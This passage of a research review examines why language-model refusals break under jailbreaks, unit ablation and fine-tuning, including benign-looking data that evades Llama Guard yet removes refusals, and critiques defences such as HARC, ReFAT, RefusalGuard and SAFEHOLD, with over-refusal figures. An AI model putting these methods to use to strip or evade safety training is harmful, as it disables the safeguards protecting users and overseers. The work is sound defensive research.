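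They scored each neuron or channel by how much its activation varied on safety prompts and on general tasks, scaled by the size of its outgoing weights. Removing the 1.3% of units most specific to safety raised the average attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell by only 1.3 points. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% raised the average attack success rate from 15.5% to 86.5%. Most other units were "complex", meaning they contributed to both safety and general ability.

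Li and Kim then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, and froze either about 7.5% of the units (the safety-critical ones and some of the complex ones) or all the units in both groups. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, in percent, based on refusal keywords:

| Model | Data | Before | Fine-tuned | About 7.5% frozen | Both groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
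| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.19 | 5.3 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| | Dolly | 0.19 | 11.92 | 3.65 | 2.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 1.54 | 14.24 | 11.2 | 10.95 |
| | Dolly | 1.54 | 61.15 | 51.38 | 40.58 |

Freezing 7.5% of the units in Llama 2 prevented about 70% of the loss of safety from fine-tuning on Dolly. It prevented only 16% in Llama 3, where the researchers had also frozen the first 12 layers to save computation.

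The type of training data probably explains much of the contrast with Lee and colleagues. Alpaca and Dolly contain few or no harmful requests, so training on them weakens refusal only as a side effect. If the frozen units keep refusals working, nothing in the data trains the model to get around them. Harmful examples directly train the model to comply, and training will change whatever parameters are not frozen to achieve this. The same difference seems to explain why an earlier defence failed, which froze a band of middle layers and had worked with ordinary instructions. When Lee and colleagues froze the recommended layers in four models and trained on harmful examples, refusal fell to 19% or less, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

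Differences in fine-tuning data can't fully explain the disagreement, because Wei and colleagues also used Alpaca and found that freezing protected their model only when they fine-tuned on ten examples and froze more than half of the safety-critical neurons. The studies selected units differently, and Li and Kim's improvements were partial, so the studies' results may conflict less than their conclusions.

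Li and Kim's controls also don't establish whether the choice of units mattered. They compared their method with LoRA and two other techniques that train few parameters, all of which did worse. This shows that changing fewer parameters isn't enough by itself to protect refusals. A more direct control would be to freeze the same number of randomly chosen units and check that the model learned the new task equally well.

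They attribute the loss to fine-tuning converting safety units to general use, but the measurements support this only weakly. After training on Dolly, more than half of the safety-critical units had become complex units, which by definition still contribute to safety. Only about 1.3% of all units moved from complex to purely general use. Refusal may depend on how strongly these units act together, which these labels don't capture.

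### Losing refusals through harmless data

Ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't always do this much damage. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the damage depends mainly on how the aligned model would have responded to the training prompts. Training on an answer to a harmless question usually has little effect on the model's tendency to refuse. But if the model would have refused that question, the same training teaches it to comply instead, just as harmful fine-tuning does.

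To test this, the researchers rewrote harmless instructions so that the aligned model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Llama Guard flagged none of the resulting examples. In the version made for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model initially refused 34.2% of the prompts, and after fine-tuning it refused 1.9%. The table shows how harmful the fine-tuned models' responses to AdvBench were, on a scale from 1 to 5:

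| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data the model tended to refuse | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The effect increased with the initial refusal rate. Four datasets paired the same 100 answers with different versions of the prompts. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in these datasets. After training on each dataset, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Each dataset had only one training run, but the steady rise with identical answers is fairly good evidence that the effect depends on training against refusals.

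Fine-tuning a model to answer harmless prompts it initially refused does not always damage its safety. In another experiment, the model initially refused 94% of one set of harmless prompts and 91% of another, but the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 5% for the first set and 69% for the second. In the first set, the words that triggered refusal followed a superficial pattern, so the model could learn to ignore them there without becoming more compliant elsewhere. The second set had no such pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety when the model has to change a lot from refusal to compliance and has no such pattern to rely on.

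An obvious way to reduce over-refusal is to collect harmless prompts that the model refuses and train it to answer them. The experiments suggest that this training could also weaken refusals of harmful requests, unless the data includes examples that preserve the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They don't show whether the model stops representing the harmful requests as harmful or only stops refusing them, because the researchers didn't probe its activations for harm.

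They compared weight changes, but the result is hard to interpret. Across all the weights in one type of attention matrix, the change from their data was much more similar to the change from ordinary harmless data (cosine 0.62) than to the change from harmful data (0.14). They then selected the 5% of weights where their data and the ordinary data had produced the most different changes. Among these, the similarity to the ordinary change fell to −0.06, but a low value is expected after selecting for differences. The similarity to the harmful change was 0.13, compared with 0.04 between the ordinary and harmful changes, so their data and the harmful data have at most a small component of change in common.

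Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found much larger effects from ordinary data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with 14,624 examples from each dataset and five training runs per combination. Harmful responses on SORRY-Bench increased substantially in every case. The rate varied between runs that differed only in random seed. After four passes through Dolly, for instance, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests.

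The researchers also trained Llama on the same questions with answers it had written itself, to separate the effect of the data's content from that of the fine-tuning process. This caused a much smaller loss of safety. The result fits Wang and colleagues' argument, since training a model on its own answers requires little change in its behaviour.

However, some of the increase in harmfulness may have a cause other than lost safety training. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the base versions. If they used those, the models had no safety fine-tuning to lose, and became more harmful partly because they learned to answer questions instead of continuing the text. Training a base model on its own answers would teach it much less about answering questions, so the control can't rule out this explanation. Repeating the experiment with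 the official instruct versions would show whether it is right.

### What the behaviour of closed models can show

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are not public, through OpenAI's own service. On average, it became safer after training on either dataset, whereas the open models became more harmful. According to the service's log, the fine-tuned model went through a safety evaluation before it became available, and OpenAI may also add safety examples during training or filter the responses. Any of these could keep refusals high even if fine-tuning had weakened the model's own tendency to refuse, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini's refusals are more deeply built in.

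An outside researcher measures the combined behaviour of the model and these safeguards. If a fine-tuned closed model complies with harmful requests, the whole system has failed on those requests. If it refuses, the refusal could come from the original training, from added safety data or from a filter. In either case, the researcher can't tell from the response whether the model still represents the requests as harmful.

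Refusal rates can also miss changes in the responses a model gives when it doesn't refuse. After fine-tuning, some of GPT-4o-mini's responses to hateful requests were more toxic, including explicit threats that the researchers had not seen from the original model. Researchers would need to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning to determine whether its representation of harm changed or only the effect of that representation on refusal. Without access to the activations, they would have to rely on the provider to run this comparison and publish the results.

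## Safeguards that act on internal representations

A defence based on a theory of why refusals fail also tests that theory. If refusals are fragile because they depend too weakly on the model's recognition of harm, strengthening that connection should make them more reliable. Latent Guard reads the harm signal without changing the model. Other defences train the model to refuse differently, or limit how later fine-tuning can change it.

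### Tying recognition to refusal

*HARC*, from July 2026, first examines three kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks that gave the model a persona suppressed its refusal signal but left its harm signal intact. Reworded requests suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed both. For the first two kinds, both signals returned strongly once the model had begun to answer, which the researchers think was too late to change the response.

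Their defence trains only a LoRA correction. It works on the two to four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct. The researchers measured the cosine between each direction and the model's activation, taking harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at a closing token of the prompt. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts were

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

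$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{refuse}})$$

where each *p* is one of the cosines. Training therefore raises both signals on harmful prompts and suppresses both on harmless ones. A second set of terms does the same for the first 32 tokens of the response. The model also practises explicit refusals, and a heavily weighted KL term keeps its token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original's.

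The researchers measure attack success as an average severity score, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Across four kinds of jailbreak, this score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B, while average capability was almost unchanged. The next table breaks down the results by part of the objective, using three of the four jailbreaks. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

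| Training | Llama severity | Llama over-refusal | Qwen severity | Qwen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9 | 0.631 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.180 | 23.9 | 0.312 | 33.9 |
| With the KL term | 0.233 | 6.5 | 0.400 | 9.6 |
| KL and prompt terms | 0.120 | 3.9 | 0.147 | 5.7 |
| KL and response terms | 0.113 | 7.8 | 0.217 | 10.4 |
| All terms | 0.120 | 3.5 | 0.173 | 2.6 |

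The KL term accounts for most of the fall in over-refusal, but it also left the models less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. Adding the terms for harm and refusal roughly halved the severity score. Because the training data stayed the same, this is good evidence that strengthening these signals helps against jailbreaks. The response terms added little safety, and Qwen did slightly better without them.

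The evidence that HARC strengthened the link between harmfulness and refusal is weaker. Its loss adds a harm term to a refusal term. If a harmful prompt gives a refusal cosine of 0.1, the refusal term is 0.4 whether the harm cosine is 0 or 0.6, so the loss doesn't make refusal depend on harm. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, but training could have strengthened each signal separately. Steering along the harmfulness direction before and after training would test the link, since a stronger link should make the same amount of steering cause more refusals.

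Requests disguised as programming tasks remained a problem, with severity falling only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama. The researchers argue that the loss has little to amplify here because the activations are almost at right angles to both directions. But the sensitivity of a cosine to a change in the activation *h* is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \cos(h, v)}{\partial h} \right\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(h, v)}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

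which is largest at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no prompts from this attack, so nothing taught the model to recognise them as harmful. Either way, a better link to refusal can't help much when the model fails to recognise the harm.

The method also worked on larger models. In Qwen2.5-72B, severity fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but the share of harmless prompts it refused on a second test, CoCoNot, rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

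### Refusing without the usual signal

ReFAT takes almost the opposite approach, training the model to refuse even when its main refusal signal is missing. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) found that four kinds of jailbreak all moved activations away from the refusal direction. Restoring the activation along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests mostly stopped the jailbreaks from working.

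During training, they removed the direction from the activations for harmful requests with probability *q*, and trained the model to refuse anyway:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful, direction removed}) - (1-q) \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{harmless})$$

ReFAT also trains only a LoRA correction. The refusal direction changes as the model trains, so the researchers recomputed it every four steps. The table gives attack success rates for plain requests, requests that another model had reworded, and requests with the refusal direction removed. The last two columns give the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered and accuracy on MMLU. All values are percentages.

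| Model | Training | Plain | Reworded | Direction removed | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.4 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 | 65.9 |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 4.9 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 65.0 |
| | ReFAT | 7.6 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.1 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 58.9 |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 13.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 58.2 |
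| | ReFAT | 5.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 88.4 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 28.7 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 5.1 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 88.4 | 52.4 |
| | ReFAT | 5.2 | 8.8 | 18.8 | 88.7 | 52.4 |

ReFAT outperformed ordinary refusal training by a large margin on reworded requests, and by a larger one when the refusal direction was removed. Over-refusal was nearly the same for both methods, but both trained on 150 XSTest prompts, so harmless prompts from another source would be a harder test.

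The results suggest that other information about harm can support refusal once training makes the model use it. But Yu and colleagues removed the direction only from harmful requests during training, so the model could have learned to treat its absence as a reason to refuse. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because results also improved on reworded requests, where nobody altered the activations. Researchers could rule it out by removing the direction from harmless prompts and checking that the model still answers. The remaining failures often involved other languages or slang, which were rare in the prompts that defined the direction.

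### Resisting prompts is different from resisting fine-tuning

To jailbreak a model, an attacker must find an input that the model fails to refuse with its existing weights. Harmful fine-tuning can instead change the weights until the model stops refusing, so a defence may work well against one attack and poorly against the other.

*HARC* shows this with its own defence. Fine-tuning the defended Llama model on about 160 harmful examples made it as harmful as the undefended model, and ordinary safety fine-tuning was undone about as quickly. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that diverts harmful activations more broadly, partly resisted up to about 400 examples. However, it was slightly weaker than HARC against jailbreaks, with a severity score of 0.120 compared with 0.092. RepBend never became harmful in this test, but even before this fine-tuning it refused 87.8% of harmless XSTest prompts.

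The researchers think HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activation space, which is also how it preserves capability. That is plausible, but Circuit Breakers also used different data and layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much of the space is changed.

### One circuit or many

Safety Circuit Alignment, the training method in *SafeEvo* (October 2026), deliberately keeps the change narrow. It finds a refusal circuit in the model before safety training and lets only that circuit's weights change:

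$$W' = W + M B A$$

Here *W* is an original MLP matrix, *BA* is a LoRA correction and *M* is a fixed mask that sets the correction to zero outside the circuit. The attention layers and all other MLP units do not change. The loss is the standard one for supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

The table compares this with an unrestricted LoRA correction and with one confined to the same number of randomly chosen units. Attack success is measured on HarmBench and over-refusal on XSTest, both in percent.

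| Model and objective | Attack success: unrestricted | Random units | Circuit | Over-refusal: unrestricted | Random units | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 17.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 17.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 0.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
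| Mistral-7B, supervised | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 16.4 | 37.7 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Training only the circuit lowered scores on three capability tests by at most 1.44 points. Its main advantage over training random units was that attacks succeeded less often, which also held on average over four training runs per model. Training random units kept over-refusal about as low, so that benefit seems to come mostly from changing fewer weights.

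Low over-refusal can also mean that a model has become less cautious in general. XSTest includes dangerous requests worded like safe ones. For Llama, 64.5% of responses to these requests were unsafe before training, 62.0% after supervised training of the circuit, and 50.5% after unrestricted training. Training the circuit taught the model to refuse obviously harmful requests but did little to help it tell similar requests apart.

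The case for spreading refusal over many components is that no single failure should then end it. Suppose that a model has three routes to refusal, any one of which is enough, and a jailbreak blocks each independently with probability 0.5. All three fail in only

$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%$$

of cases. ReFAT aims for this kind of redundancy. But harmful fine-tuning doesn't block routes independently, because its gradient pushes against every route that makes refusal more likely. Redundancy should therefore protect better against prompts and ablations than against further training.

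Confining safety training to a circuit reduces the capability a model loses, but offers no obvious protection against later fine-tuning. Independent searches found refusal circuits that shared fewer than half of their units, which suggests that many parts of the model can influence whether it refuses. Although *SafeEvo* doesn't test this, harmful training could probably change refusal through units outside the trained circuit, much as it worked through other parts of the model when researchers froze the lower layers.

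### Keeping the refusal directions still

RefusalGuard tries to protect an existing refusal mechanism while someone else fine-tunes the model. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first find a small set of refusal directions in the aligned model. They then freeze all its weights and train small edits to its activations. The objective penalises the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions:

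$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h) \rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the original activation, $\tilde h$ is the edited one, and *P* keeps only the part along the refusal directions. If the first coordinate represents refusal, an edit of (3, 4) has a penalty of 9*λ*, because changes to the second coordinate aren't penalized.

After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, attacks on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 67.5% to 75% of the time with ordinary LoRA and 0.9% to 3% of the time with RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard reduced capability more than the other defences did, with Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, at 67% instead of 76%. When the fine-tuning data was harmless mathematics, RefusalGuard lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, and attack success was 3.5% to 5% instead of 34% to 39%.

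Other scores in the same experiments cast doubt on the near-zero attack rates. With RefusalGuard, 21% to 35% of responses in the harmful fine-tuning test received the highest harmfulness ratings. For Gemma on AdvBench, the reported refusal rate was 98.7%, yet 22.6% of responses received those ratings, so at least 21% must have been counted as both refusals and severely harmful. These responses may have opened with a refusal and then given harmful help.

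LoRA is also an imperfect comparison, because it changes weights instead of activations. A separate test gives better evidence that the penalty helps, because it varied only the penalty. Attack success on Llama was 41% with no penalty, 12% at *λ* = 0.1 and 7% at *λ* = 0.5. Testing a penalty on random directions would show whether the refusal directions matter, or whether any limit on the edits would work as well. Even a perfect penalty wouldn't guarantee safety, because later layers can turn a change in an unprotected direction into a change in refusal.

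### Protecting the response instead

SAFEHOLD, described in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), protects the model's outputs without constraining its activations. Its researchers fine-tuned code-writing models on 300 harmful examples. New probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the late layers (AUROC above 0.97), even though three models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests on one test. In one fine-tuned model, 22 of the 32 responses with an initial refusal probability of at least 0.9 began with a refusal but then gave harmful content.

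Before fine-tuning, the provider selects eight harmful prompts and records the original model's first-token probabilities on them. Each training step then combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{user data}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first token}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full refusal}}$$

The first-token loss is the KL divergence from the recorded probabilities, and the full-refusal loss trains the model on every token of a fixed refusal. Training again updates only a LoRA correction. The table gives averages over five models, with attack success measured on three sets of harmful coding requests.

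| Training | Attack success (%) | XSTest over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 4.3 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1 | 59.0 |
| First-token loss only | 71.9 | 13.6 |
| First-token loss and first refusal token | 61.7 | 4.9 |
| Full-refusal loss only | 43.3 | 5.8 |
| SAFEHOLD | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| SAFEHOLD, half the weight on full refusal | 48.5 | 13.3 |
| SAFEHOLD, twice the weight on full refusal | 37.6 | 15.7 |

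Training on the whole refusal clearly helped, which fits the earlier finding that extending safety training beyond the first tokens can be useful. SAFEHOLD also made the models safer than they originally were, so it added refusal training as well as preserving the existing training.

The results depend heavily on the chosen weights. Halving or doubling the weight on the full refusal made both measures much worse, though these ablations used a single random seed. Some of the other results don't obviously follow from the method. Models trained to comply with harmful requests apparently refused 59% of harmless ones, and the defended models solved 48.4% of HumanEval programming problems, compared with 42.0% for the original models.

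### Why closer geometry is not proof of cause

SAFEHOLD brought the models' internal measurements closer to their original values. Harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and SAFEHOLD recovered 63–83% of the loss. The average angle between each model's harm-related direction and the original one was 54.4° without the defence and 20.4° with it.

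The smaller angle could be a result of restored refusal instead of its cause. Like other directions computed from harmful and harmless requests, this one may include a refusal signal. In this invented example, the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents refusal:

| Model | Difference between harmful and harmless prompts | Angle from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3) | 0° |
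| Harmful fine-tuning | (2, 0) | 56° |
| With the defence | (2, 1.5) | 19° |

The angles are close to the reported averages, but the harm signal never changes. Restoring half of the refusal signal is enough to produce the whole effect. The high probe scores after undefended fine-tuning also show that probes can still detect harm after a direction has rotated a long way.

Alternatively, the safety losses may have kept the model closer to the original, preserving both its refusals and its geometry. To test whether the angle matters, researchers could rotate the direction back in an undefended model and see whether refusals return. An equally large rotation in an unrelated direction could serve as a control.

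### How demanding the tests were

The five checks that Lee and colleagues proposed for defences include testing against someone who knows the method, varying the amount of harmful data and measuring over-refusal. None of these defences passes all three:

| Defence | Test by someone who knows it | Harmful fine-tuning data | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARC | None | Increasing amounts; fails by about 160 examples | XSTest and CoCoNot |
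| ReFAT | Partial: removes the refusal direction | None in the main experiments | XSTest |
| Safety Circuit Alignment | None | None | XSTest |
| RefusalGuard | None | Ten examples | None |
| SAFEHOLD | None | 300 examples, for one or two passes | XSTest |

ReFAT comes closest to being tested against an attacker who knows the method, but such an attacker could look for other directions that control refusal. RefusalGuard's test with ten examples is particularly weak, because freezing layers also worked with about that many and failed with more. SAFEHOLD was tested with much more harmful data, but not with data that a user had designed with its fixed prompts and refusal text in mind.

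Like the modified objective that Qi and colleagues tested, RefusalGuard and SAFEHOLD protect a model only when whoever fine-tunes it uses them.
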